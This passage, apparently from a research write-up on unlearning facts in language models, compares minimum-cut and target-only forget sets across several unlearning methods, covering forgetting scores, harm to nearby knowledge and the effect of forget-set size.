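When both sets have 236 examples, the one chosen by minimum cut still leads to more forgetting with all five methods, so selection has an effect beyond size. But with plain NPO, its lead falls from 0.132 to 0.033, so three quarters of the original lead came from using more examples. With the other four methods, that share is between a third and two thirds.

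The minimum cut also harms nearby knowledge more in every case. Plain gradient ascent gains 0.055 in forgetting and loses 0.112 in local consistency, which looks like a poor trade. NPO with retain training gains 0.167 and loses only 0.033. Even with the number of examples matched, a stronger setting on the target-only set might have reached the same forgetting with less harm to local consistency. Plotting forgetting against local consistency over several settings would test this.

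The forgetting score somewhat favours the minimum cut, because it tests the supporting facts and only the minimum cut includes them by design. The target-only sets still score surprisingly high, probably because training on them also damages facts close to the targets, which breaks many chains by accident.

The same study also varies the number of facts to forget. The minimum cut's average forgetting score falls from 0.99 with 50 facts to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The researchers added facts in order of how many supporting chains they have, so the sets differ in composition as well as size. They suggest that their search finds a smaller share of the chains behind the later facts, which would mean that more of those facts can still be inferred.
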